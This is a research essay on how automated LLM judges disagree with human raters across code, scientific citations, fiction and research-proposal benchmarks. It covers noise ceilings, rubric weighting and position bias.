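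The disagreements would also affect which model someone chose to use. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 competing models separately by human votes and by each judge's votes, and the judges' rankings had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the human ranking.

### Near-unanimous judges and divided people

Sometimes people have no clear preference and automated judges have a very strong one. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of getting a language model to analyse a collection of documents. One used a single prompt, and the other led the model through a series of operations in which it identified hidden assumptions, looked for what was missing, found patterns and challenged its own conclusions. The collections contained 758 documents in total and covered machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

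Judges from three model families scored the structured analyses 8% to 32% higher than the single-prompt versions, depending on the field. Four experts compared the two without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

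Four people are too few to show what experts in general prefer, and their comments are more useful than their votes. The judges gave the structured version its highest marks for stating assumptions explicitly, but the experts who preferred the other version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. A student might find the same passage useful, so the judges may be right for some readers.

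When judges from two model families chose between the versions without any criteria, they picked the structured one 96.2% of the time, so the scoring rubric did not cause the preference.

Something similar happens with fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by a model that reasons before writing with stories by one that does not. People preferred the reasoning model's stories 58.0% of the time, while a panel of five automated judges preferred them 98.3% of the time. Three of the five judges were versions of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the panel's near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

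In this case the judges and people tended to favour the same model's stories, so either could be used to identify the better model. But a developer who used the judges to measure the size of the improvement would greatly overestimate how much readers noticed it.

### When experts have different tastes

Experts can also disagree with one another so much that it is unclear what an automated judge should match. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solved the same problem but differed in one respect: the amount of commenting, how far the code was divided into functions, readability, or computational complexity. They hired 73 people with software engineering experience and assigned three of them to rate each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

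In one pair, both versions compute Fibonacci numbers, but the first has a single comment and the second explains almost every line. One expert rated the pair 5, and the other two rated it 1. GPT-5 rated it 3, which is close to the experts' average but does not match any expert's preference.

Across the dataset, two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. GPT-5's ratings differed from the average of the three experts by 1.85 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 1.49. The first figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because an average of three ratings varies less than a single rating. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a fourth expert would differ from the average of the other three by about 1.4 points. By that standard, Claude was about as close to the experts as another expert would be, while GPT-5 was noticeably further away.

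Yet GPT-5 came closest to the experts' overall distribution of ratings. The other models mostly used the ends of the scale, while GPT-5 gave slight and strong preferences in about the same proportions as the experts, but gave many of them to the wrong pairs. A developer who compared only the distributions of human and model scores would have picked GPT-5 from the five models.

Mokhova and colleagues read 20 of the pairs on which GPT-5 disagreed with at least one expert about complexity. In some, GPT-5 had preferred the code that ran faster on typical inputs, while the expert may have been thinking of the worst case. Both are reasonable readings of the question. The other disagreements had little to do with standards, because GPT-5 had let comments, readability or the use of a popular library influence its judgement of efficiency, or had sometimes ignored well-known facts about how fast an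 algorithm runs.

The models' choices did not reliably match their stated preferences. Each model chose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two snippets that matched those descriptions. GPT-5's choices were consistent only 25% of the time, Claude's 27% and Gemini 3 Flash's 35%. Chance would give 50%, so these three models tended to pick the opposite of their stated preference. Some smaller models scored above 80%, but mainly because they always picked the option in the same position. The people passed a test of whether they could tell the versions apart, although they did not have to state a general preference first.

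### Citations in scientific answers

Hou and colleagues ran the same four judges, with the same prompt, on two collections of scientific answers, SciArena and ResearchQA. A gap that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of one group of raters. The 12,249 comparisons already mentioned come from SciArena, while ResearchQA has only 169, made by 31 annotators at PhD level.

People preferred more diverse sources in both collections, but fewer citations overall. An increase of one standard deviation in the relative diversity of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points in SciArena and 11.7 in ResearchQA. In SciArena, the automated judges favoured diverse sources more strongly than people did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 points.

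The results for length were less consistent. In SciArena, the judges favoured longer answers and people did not, but in ResearchQA, people favoured them more strongly than the judges did. There, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points with people, and by only 5.9 to 11.2 points with the three judges it significantly affected. Whether judges seem to overvalue or undervalue length therefore depends on the collection.

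The two collections used different annotators and instructions, which may explain the reversal. Another possible reason is that ResearchQA compared only two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one model wrote longer answers and people preferred them for other reasons, length would appear to explain some of that preference.

In ResearchQA, people also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match their reference lists, by about 10 points for each standard deviation of mismatch. The judges showed no comparable penalty, so they seem to lack this standard.

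Errors in references did have some effect on the judges. When Hou and colleagues changed the publication years in an answer's reference list, or shuffled the words in its titles, every judge became 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. Wrong years in the past lowered the judges' preference more than years in the future, even though future years are impossible and should be easier to catch. Attaching the wrong web address to each title lowered their preference by only 2 to 4 points.

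Only the people could open the cited sources, so giving the automated judges the same access may remove some of the disagreement over citations without teaching them a new standard.

### Passing the tests and pleasing the maintainer

The simplest automated judge of code is a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its patch passes the tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

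For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches merged would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

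Not all the rejections point to an unstated standard. Some patches did not fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else, which the tests missed because they were incomplete. The rejections for code quality are more relevant. They were for verbose code, poor style and failure to follow the project's conventions, which tests of the program's behaviour would not normally catch.

The maintainers' verdicts on human patches also show how much the final decision depends on judgement. The projects had already accepted these patches, and the maintainers rated them, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable, but still wanted changes to almost a third of them. Standards may have risen since the patches were accepted, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual checking tools. They may also have judged the patches differently from the colleagues who approved them.

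METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half is weak evidence about current models.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write tests for their own particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail them. METR looked for such cases by giving the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. A maintainer would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those problems. When the tests were wrong on this benchmark, then, they were usually too lenient.

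FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to grade what maintainers look for. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present the first version and ask whether a maintainer would "actually merge this PR" (a pull request, or proposed change). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions. Cognition thus had maintainers write down some of the standards that tests leave out.

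Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. In a comparison Anthropic published a month later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. The benchmark is harder than SWE-bench Verified in other ways too, so maintainers' standards alone cannot explain the low score.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI applied the same idea to its own work, giving six models 11 of its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The group wanted to hold the models to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average.

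Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results for newer models that Epoch AI published in November 2026. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when Epoch AI's staff graded the work by hand. The benchmarks in the index mostly don't measure whatever difference the staff saw between the two models. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using them as graders.

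Epoch AI's staff wrote and applied the rubric. They know what a good Epoch AI article looks like, but these are the standards of one small organisation, and another employer might have ranked the models differently.

### Patterns and reversals

Automated judges often give more weight than people to visible signs of thoroughness. They favoured fuller explanations in chats about code, validation and more tool calls in data analysis, and assumptions spelled out one by one in expert reports. People more often favoured features that made an output quicker to take in, such as charts, clear code and fewer citations. This may be because reading takes people time and effort, while an automated judge can read a long report in seconds and never has to use it.

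This explanation does not cover every result. DSArena users usually chose the analysis that had taken longer to produce, and ResearchQA annotators strongly preferred longer answers. People seem willing to read more when they think the extra material is worth having, but the studies do not measure that directly.

Automated judges gave explicit code too little weight in completions, although it saved the reader work. They gave explicit assumptions too much weight in expert reports, although experts already knew those assumptions. So a general preference for explicitness doesn't explain where automated judges disagree with people.

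Automated judges are also often more uniform than people, as with the stories and the structured reports. This is partly to be expected, because a group of people with mixed tastes will split on many pairs, while several judges trained on similar data may all make the same choice. A 58% preference among people could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers one kind of story, or that a modest majority strongly prefers it. A judge that picks that kind 98% of the time doesn't reproduce either pattern.

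An unstated standard that shows up clearly in one experiment can be absent from the next. In *Justice is less blind, and less legalistic, than we thought*, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had professional judges decide an appeal against a conviction. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that these judges were more likely than law students to side with a sympathetic defendant, and that precedent influenced them less. GPT-4o behaved like the students and followed precedent.

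The professional judges did not mention sympathy when they explained their decisions. According to *Judge AI* (2026), 61% of them cited precedent, compared with 99% of GPT-4o's explanations. Anyone reading only these explanations would have thought that the judges and GPT-4o were applying much the same standard, and that GPT-4o applied it more thoroughly.

But in a later experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, sympathy had no effect on professional judges, although they still paid little attention to the law. Like the judges, the GPT model that *Silicon Formalism* tested on the same task did not favour the more sympathetic side.

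## When does disagreement reveal a shared standard?

If an automated judge prefers answer B about the wool jumper and Anna prefers A, the judge may lack a standard that people share. But Anna's label may also be noise, perhaps because she misread B, or it may reflect a personal taste. The judge may also have picked B because of its position. Only a missing standard would be a good reason to add an item to the rubric.

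Showing Anna the pair again, asking other people and swapping the order of the two answers would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers can rarely run all these checks on a single pair, so they mostly use agreement rates across many pairs. To interpret such a rate, they need to know how high it could be.

### The noise ceiling

Even a judge that had learned people's standards perfectly would disagree with some of their labels, because people make mistakes. The highest agreement rate such a judge could reach on average is called the noise ceiling. Two people's labels for the same pairs are enough to estimate it roughly.

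Assume that every pair has a shared verdict, which is the choice people would make if they applied their common standards without error. Assume also that each rater independently gives that verdict with probability p. Two raters then agree if both give the shared verdict or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The probability p that a rater gives the shared verdict is about 0.87 if two raters agree on 77% of pairs, and about 0.62 if they agree on 53%. A judge that always gave the shared verdict would match a rater's label with probability p, so p is the ceiling on a judge's expected score. A judge that scored 60% would be far below the ceiling in the first case but almost at it in the second.

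An automated judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. When two people's judgements are compared, both people's mistakes lower the rate of agreement.

The formula overstates the ceiling when some pairs are harder than others. If half the pairs are obvious and half are toss-ups, raters agree on 75% of all pairs. The formula then gives a ceiling of 85%, but no judge could expect to do better than 75%.

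The formula also goes wrong when raters make the same mistakes. If confident wording impresses both raters, they will agree more often, and the formula will count this bias as part of the shared verdict. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it can come from different preferences as well as from mistakes. If 62% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 38% always prefer the longer one, two random raters will agree 53% of the time even though nobody has made a mistake.

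### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals were about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test was not designed to catch.

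The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

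The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so each pair could serve as held-out raters for the other. A held-out rater is someone whose judgements played no part in making the labels being tested.

Baig and colleagues then built the test from the revised scores:

1. They took every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored with strong confidence, and used that researcher's preference as the label.
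2. They kept only pairs with a difference of at least two points, which left 166.
3. They let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, because one of them was in 40. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do on the test by drawing a held-out rater's score for each proposal in a pair and checking which was higher. The higher-scored proposal matched the label 77% of the time across the 85 pairs without a tie. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different questions, so the two scores often came from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

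The 19 models tested got the same rubric as the researchers. Their scores ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The newest model, Claude Opus 5, came out about six weeks after Fable 5 and scored 51%.

### What the researchers disagreed about

When the researchers worked alone, their preferences matched those of held-out raters only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Under the ceiling formula, these rates correspond to a rise in p from 0.62 to 0.80.

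After the discussions, agreement rose only for strong-confidence preferences, from 59% to 68%. Across all confidence levels, it fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. So the discussions may have helped people judge which of their opinions deserved confidence, without bringing their opinions closer together in general. Averaging each researcher's score with their partner's, without any discussion, gave 57%, which suggests that talking did more than cancel out random errors.

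Each figure comes from only about 60 or 70 comparisons, so a nine-point rise could be chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 preferences behind the 68%. That researcher's agreement rate was only 62%, compared with 59% for all the preferences they had formed alone.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 assign a main cause to each of 129 disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher misread the proposal, and in 6% both found it confusing. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 9% arose because one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability (how feasible the project was) and novelty. A further 5% were about how fully a proposal had to answer its question, and the rest had other causes.

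Only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about how much weight to give different criteria. Two researchers can both want a project that works and still disagree because one expects it to fail. An automated judge can also share people's standards but disagree with them about the facts, and adding a rubric item would not fix that.

Noise this heavy can hide real differences between outputs. In a separate comparison, researchers chose between proposals from the same system and paraphrased human proposals, without discussing them or rating their confidence. They chose each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result would probably have been the same even if one kind had been better.

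### What the models responded to

The rubric told researchers and models to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals answered it well enough. Yet 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on this criterion when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different questions.

This shortcut sharply lowered the models' accuracy. Five of them, including Fable 5, averaged 29% on the 18 pairs with a shared question. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models tended to pick the proposals that the researchers rejected. Hiding the question raised the average to 47%, so the shortcut explains why the models did worse than guessing. It doesn't explain why they failed to do much better, since held-out researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs.

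Rewarding an answer for addressing the question is usually sensible. It counts as a bias here only because the rubric ruled it out.

Novelty is more likely to be something the models missed. Baig and colleagues asked the five models which proposal in each pair was newer, which was more important and which was more tractable, then compared the answers with the researchers' labels and the models' own choices.

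| Models' rating of | Correlation with researchers' labels | Correlation with models' own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.22 to 0.12 |
| Importance | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| Tractability | −0.42 to −0.29 | −0.44 to −0.28 |

The models could apparently recognise the kind of novelty that researchers liked, but gave it almost no weight when choosing between proposals. The rubric penalised proposals that added nothing to published work, but it seems to have lacked a standard for how much novelty should count relative to other strengths. Researchers also tended to prefer proposals that the models considered less tractable, so they may have been rewarding ambition rather than novelty itself.

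One recorded discussion fits both patterns. The proposal was to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, leave detectable traces. One researcher defended it as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and was "just executing the prompt". A judge that rewards proposals for answering the question would probably have rated it highly for doing what the prompt asked, which was the second researcher's objection.

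Examples of the researchers' judgements did not reliably help the models. Baig and colleagues put the scores and comments for 30 questions in the prompt and tested the models on pairs from other questions. Compared with the rubric alone, the examples raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48% to 54%, but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Fable 5's score barely changed.

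The models often used the examples to look for individual tastes. One justification described a researcher as a conservative scorer who marked down work that relied on synthetic data. This was reasonable, since the task was to predict that researcher's score, but it may reveal little about what researchers have in common.

### How strong is the case for a missing standard?

The sample is too small to support much on its own. On 92 independent pairs, a judge that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5 is at the top edge of that band and the other 18 models are inside it, but the best of 19 guessers could easily end up near the edge too. The true band is probably wider, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Chance could also explain a score a few points below 50%, so a model with such a score has not necessarily learned the wrong standard.

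Two results are better evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions when it could see those questions, and its overall score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

The gap between the models and the researchers is also uncertain. The 77% depends partly on which pairs Baig and colleagues removed to stop some proposals from appearing too often. When they removed pairs at random instead, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. Four proposals still appeared ten times each. Excluding them left 52 pairs, on which the researchers scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. With so few pairs, an eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

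Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so some of what the models missed may be those two people's tastes. Their tastes alone would not explain the labels, though, since held-out raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

Filtering for confidence and large score gaps also makes the labels more reliable than the held-out ratings, which breaks the assumption that all raters have the same p. If label-makers match the shared verdict with probability p and held-out raters with probability q, then:

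agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the held-out researchers and the labels are equally reliable, 77% agreement between them implies a ceiling of 87%. If the labels were always right, q would be 0.77 and the ceiling would be 100%. A model that reached 77% would therefore match the held-out researchers but could still improve.

Another objection is that the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. The benchmark's makers reply that a capable reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time more efficiently when it isn't prompted to imitate a discussion. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning supports this, but it was the only model that clearly improved in both formats they tried. They also accept that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The 77% does not measure how well a researcher working alone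 would predict the final labels.

The selection of proposals may have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 generated 80 for each question, and language models then did most of the filtering and polishing that left three. This probably removed many of the weaknesses that models can detect, leaving differences that are harder for them to judge. Models might come closer to the researchers' judgements on an ordinary set of proposals that includes some obviously bad ones.

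Low scores on this test also don't show that models have poor research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models and human experts design experiments for eight fixed AI research problems, and graded the experiments by their results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But *TasteVal* supplied the problems, and much of what makes a proposal good is the choice of problem. The researchers' preferences have not been checked against results, so a model that disagreed with them could be right about which projects would succeed.

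Together, the results make a missing standard plausible but leave its size very uncertain. Researchers who had not talked to one another agreed on what they liked, and the models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better than the models' choices did.

### Separating the explanations

Swapping the order of the outputs is the easiest check for position bias, but a model may also change its answer when it sees the same prompt again, so only the change beyond what repetition causes is evidence of bias. In TASTE, swapping the proposals moved Qwen3.7-Max's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, while repeating the prompt in the same order moved them by 16. For Fable 5, both figures were 4.

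Averaging the verdicts over both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it does not restore the information the judge ignored. A judge that always picks the first output scores 50%. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, yet across the 19 models, those whose probabilities changed more when the outputs were swapped still tended to score lower (correlation −0.46).

Experimenters can also add or remove other irrelevant cues. For example, they could add "I have checked this carefully" to the worse of two answers, with no sign of any checking, and see whether the judge switches to preferring it. If the judge switches and people do not, it uses a shortcut that people don't. If both switch, they share a bias that can't be seen in the agreement rate. Hiding the question in TASTE was a test of this kind, and so were Hou and colleagues' shuffled titles and false publication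 years. Experimenters have to guess which cues matter, so a judge that passes may still depend on a cue that nobody tested.

Held-out raters help find the pairs worth reading closely. In TASTE, the majority of held-out ratings supported the label on 63 pairs. Fable 5 got 64% of these right, which leaves about 23 on which it disagreed with both the label and most of the held-out ratings. A standard the model is missing is most likely to show up in those 23. The pairs on which the held-out raters contradicted the label are less useful, because the label may reflect a quirk or a mistake.

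A developer may also want to know whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. It sets aside each person in turn and checks, on each example, whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining people. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person, and it passes if, with that allowance, it does at least as well as half the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some prompt.

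A judge can pass this test without having learned people's standards. If researchers agree with one another 53% of the time, a judge that flips a coin will agree with them 50% of the time, and the test's allowance may be enough for it to pass. A judge that favours long answers can also pass if people make enough mistakes. The test is therefore most informative when people agree with one another much more often than they would by chance.

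All these comparisons require several people to label the same pairs, and a small overlap gives only a rough ceiling. Suppose that two raters' true agreement is 77%, so that the formula gives a ceiling of 87%. Their measured agreement, and the ceiling calculated from it, will usually fall within these ranges:

| Pairs labelled by both raters | Measured agreement | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
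| 50 | 65% to 89% | 78% to 94% |
| 100 | 69% to 85% | 81% to 92% |
| 400 | 73% to 81% | 84% to 89% |

The calculation is much less stable near chance. The 53% agreement in TASTE came from 370 comparisons. Even if they were all independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 58%, and the ceiling anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Many studies have too few pairs to compare a judge with chance or with another judge. If a judge's true agreement rate is 60%, a study needs about 190 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of finding a rate significantly above 50%. It needs about 1,250 pairs per judge to have the same chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 70% and 75%, or fewer if both judges assess the same pairs.

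A study with 600 labels should have more than one person label some of the pairs. If every label went to a different pair, the judge's agreement rate would be precise, but there would be no rate of agreement between people to serve as a ceiling. One reasonable split is to have one person label each of 300 pairs, have two people label each of another 100, and use the remaining 100 labels to show raters some of their earlier pairs again. The repeats distinguish raters who keep changing their minds from raters who consistently disagree with one another.

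## Why does a written rubric not close the gap?

When a judge misses a standard that people share, the natural remedy is to add it to the rubric, if someone can put it into words, but researchers have found failures at each of the four steps this takes. Someone has to think of the criterion and then give it a sensible weight. The judge has to interpret the criterion as people do, and then apply it even when the judge would otherwise choose the other answer.

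### The criterion is missing

Many requirements follow from a request without appearing in it. Someone who wants blockchain explained to their grandparents does not want jargon, and a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest. Both examples come from *RubricBench*, whose annotators wrote their rubrics from the request alone, before seeing any answers. Across its 1,147 pairs, judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with these rubrics than with rubrics written by models. Extra computation kept improving results with human rubrics but soon stopped helping with model-written ones.

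Models may fail to identify implicit requirements, or they may identify them but leave them out because rubrics are short. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the standard procedure has a model read the request and write only four to seven questions.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured the two failures separately. Its tasks came from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and other advisers make before a company signs a major deal. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each test task, such as whether the summary gave the total contract value of $43.2 million. Without seeing these, GPT-5.6 Sol generated 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. It searched the documents freely, then clause by clause, then by following names from one document to another, and then by checking stated facts.

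On the four test tasks, the candidates covered an average of 87.6% of the experts' criteria. A program then ranked the candidates without access to the experts' list, and its top 60 covered only 34.9%. The best possible 60 would have covered the full 87.6%, so the 52.7-point drop came entirely from selection.

The ranking program was crude because it favoured candidates that resembled many others, so its top 60 probably repeated a few concerns in different words. No real method could match a selection made using the experts' list. But selection does seem hard, because two methods that used a language model to prune the list made it worse by discarding useful criteria. The size of the gap is uncertain, since there were only four test tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol itself matched the candidates to the experts' criteria.

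Finding more criteria required a new kind of search. Adding the clause-by-clause search raised coverage by 10 points, while generating more candidates with the existing searches raised it by at most 1.5 points.

A rubric with 60 of 400 possible criteria gives the other 340 a weight of zero. On these tasks, the model could list most of what an expert would check, but the program that chose from the list had no good way to identify the criteria the expert thought were worth checking. Methods that write rubrics from preference pairs are designed to infer this from people's choices.

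### The weights are missing

Pan and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether a rubric supports a verdict. For each criterion, x is 1 if answer A is better, −1 if answer B is better and 0 if they are equal. The weights, w, add up to 1:

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The rubric supports A only if the gap is above zero under every weighting it permits, and B only if the gap is below zero under all of them. Otherwise, the pair is undecided.

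In the example about getting to campus, the longer answer wins on travel options and cost and loses on the other two criteria. The first set of weights puts it ahead by 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40, and swapping the weights puts it behind by 0.40. A rubric without weights is consistent with both results, so it can't determine which answer is better.

The rubric's writer could settle this by setting minimum weights instead of exact ones. If options and cost must each weigh at least 0.30, the other two criteria can weigh at most 0.40 together, and the longer answer wins by at least 0.20.

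The six models that Pan and colleagues tested without reasoning always picked the right answer when it was better on some criteria and worse on none, and they always recognised when two answers were equal. When criteria conflicted, they resorted to counting how many favoured each answer. If the count was tied, any winner they named was the answer shown first.

Scoring a response by the number of criteria it meets gives each criterion equal weight, so a rubric writer who splits brevity into three items may triple its influence without intending to.

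Reasoning models can follow the rule, but they cannot recover weights they were not given. When told to leave conflicts undecided, GPT-6.1-sol never named a winner. When the prompt did not specify the trade-offs, it named one in 176 of 400 trials, usually without stating the assumption behind its choice. It had judged every criterion correctly in 153 of those 176 trials, so misreading the answers was rarely the cause.

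These were artificial tasks, such as simple sums with a required word and a word limit, so the rate may be very different in ordinary use. A judge asked which answer is better can also reasonably name a winner, as most people would. But a developer who sees only the verdict cannot tell which weights produced it.

Missing weights may affect only a minority of real comparisons. Pan and colleagues also analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two models on four criteria and then overall. In 78.0% of cases, one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so the weights did not matter. Among those cases where the person picked an overall winner, they picked the other model only 0.9% of the time.

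They then let each criterion weigh between 0.20 and 0.40, a plausible range. This settles any case in which three criteria favour one model and the fourth favours the other, because the three together weigh at least 0.60 and the fourth at most 0.40. It decided only another 756 comparisons, and the verdicts disagreed with people's overall choices in 3.9% of them, about four times the rate for comparisons that needed no weights.

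These figures probably understate how often criteria conflict, because the same person scored the criteria and chose the winner. Someone who likes a model overall may give it high marks for everything.

### People read the criterion differently

Two people can use the same rubric with the same weights and still disagree about which answer is more helpful. Pan and colleagues studied this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also give an overall preference. The researchers predicted that a person would prefer an answer overall if that person judged it better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

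Predictions based on a person's own scores were wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%), compared with 780 (28.8%) for predictions based on the average scores of the other three people. Using the scores of just one other person raised the error rate by about as much, so averaging was not the cause. None of the 80 people in the analysis was easier to predict from other people's scores than from their own.

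The comparison doesn't separate differences in what people mean by "helpful" from other causes of disagreement. A rater who already prefers answer A may mark it as more helpful and more truthful, so her criterion scores would partly repeat her verdict and make the 0.6% misleadingly low. The other raters may also have been careless, or noticed different mistakes. Having people score the criteria and choose a winner on separate days would show how much of the gap comes from raters matching their scores to their verdicts.

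Some participants in Shankar and colleagues' study used the same words about hashtags for two different requirements. Abstract terms leave more room for such differences in meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. The judge still has to decide the borderline cases. Using several judges may not help, because they can all agree on a flawed interpretation, as *PReMISE* (2026) points out.

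Automated judges also score criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues found 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four raters agreed about every criterion but the criteria conflicted. They showed each pair in both orders to four reasoning models and told them to leave conflicts undecided. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, and the three open-weight models did so in 54% to 86% of theirs. Every such verdict followed correctly from the model's own criterion scores, which showed no conflict, so more precise instructions for combining the scores would not have changed it.

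### Scoring answers separately loses the comparison

Many rubric-based judges score each answer on its own and then compare the totals. If both jumper answers give a working method, both earn the points for it, even if one method is much easier to follow. A judge that compared the answers on that criterion could take the difference into account.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for code, including games and web pages. For each of 3,785 pairs, the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to predict whether people had preferred A, preferred B or called it a tie.

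| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without written criteria | 60.4% |
| Criteria, with each answer scored separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, with the two answers compared on each | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Always picking A would have scored about 45%, so separate scoring removed roughly a third of the judge's advantage over that strategy. Accuracy seems to have fallen while the judge was scoring the criteria, before any totals were calculated. When the judge received the separate scores and made the final choice itself, its accuracy was still no higher than 53.3%.

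Comparing the answers on each criterion reversed the loss, but was only 1.4 points better than using no written criteria. Most of the full method's further improvement came from guidance based on earlier cases where the judge and people had disagreed.

Direct comparison also brings back position bias. The judge favoured the first answer on 44.4% of criteria and the second on 31.5%. Li and colleagues repeated every comparison with the answers swapped and discarded the roughly one third of criterion verdicts that changed. This raised accuracy by one point.

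One CriterAlign example shows that a judge can use criteria to reach a good verdict for poor reasons. Two programs were supposed to draw Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell depends on three cells in the row above. Without criteria, the judge chose the first program because it was simpler. CriterAlign chose the second, and the reasons it gave included colourful output and consistent treatment of the edges.

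But the first program, as printed, applies the wrong rule. It gives the wrong result for three of the eight possible combinations of cells, and would draw a single diagonal line instead of the triangle that Rule 30 produces. None of the five criteria listed in support of the verdict covers this error. Under one of them, the second program gets credit for letting users change the number of rows while it runs, which neither program does.

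### The judge follows its own preferences

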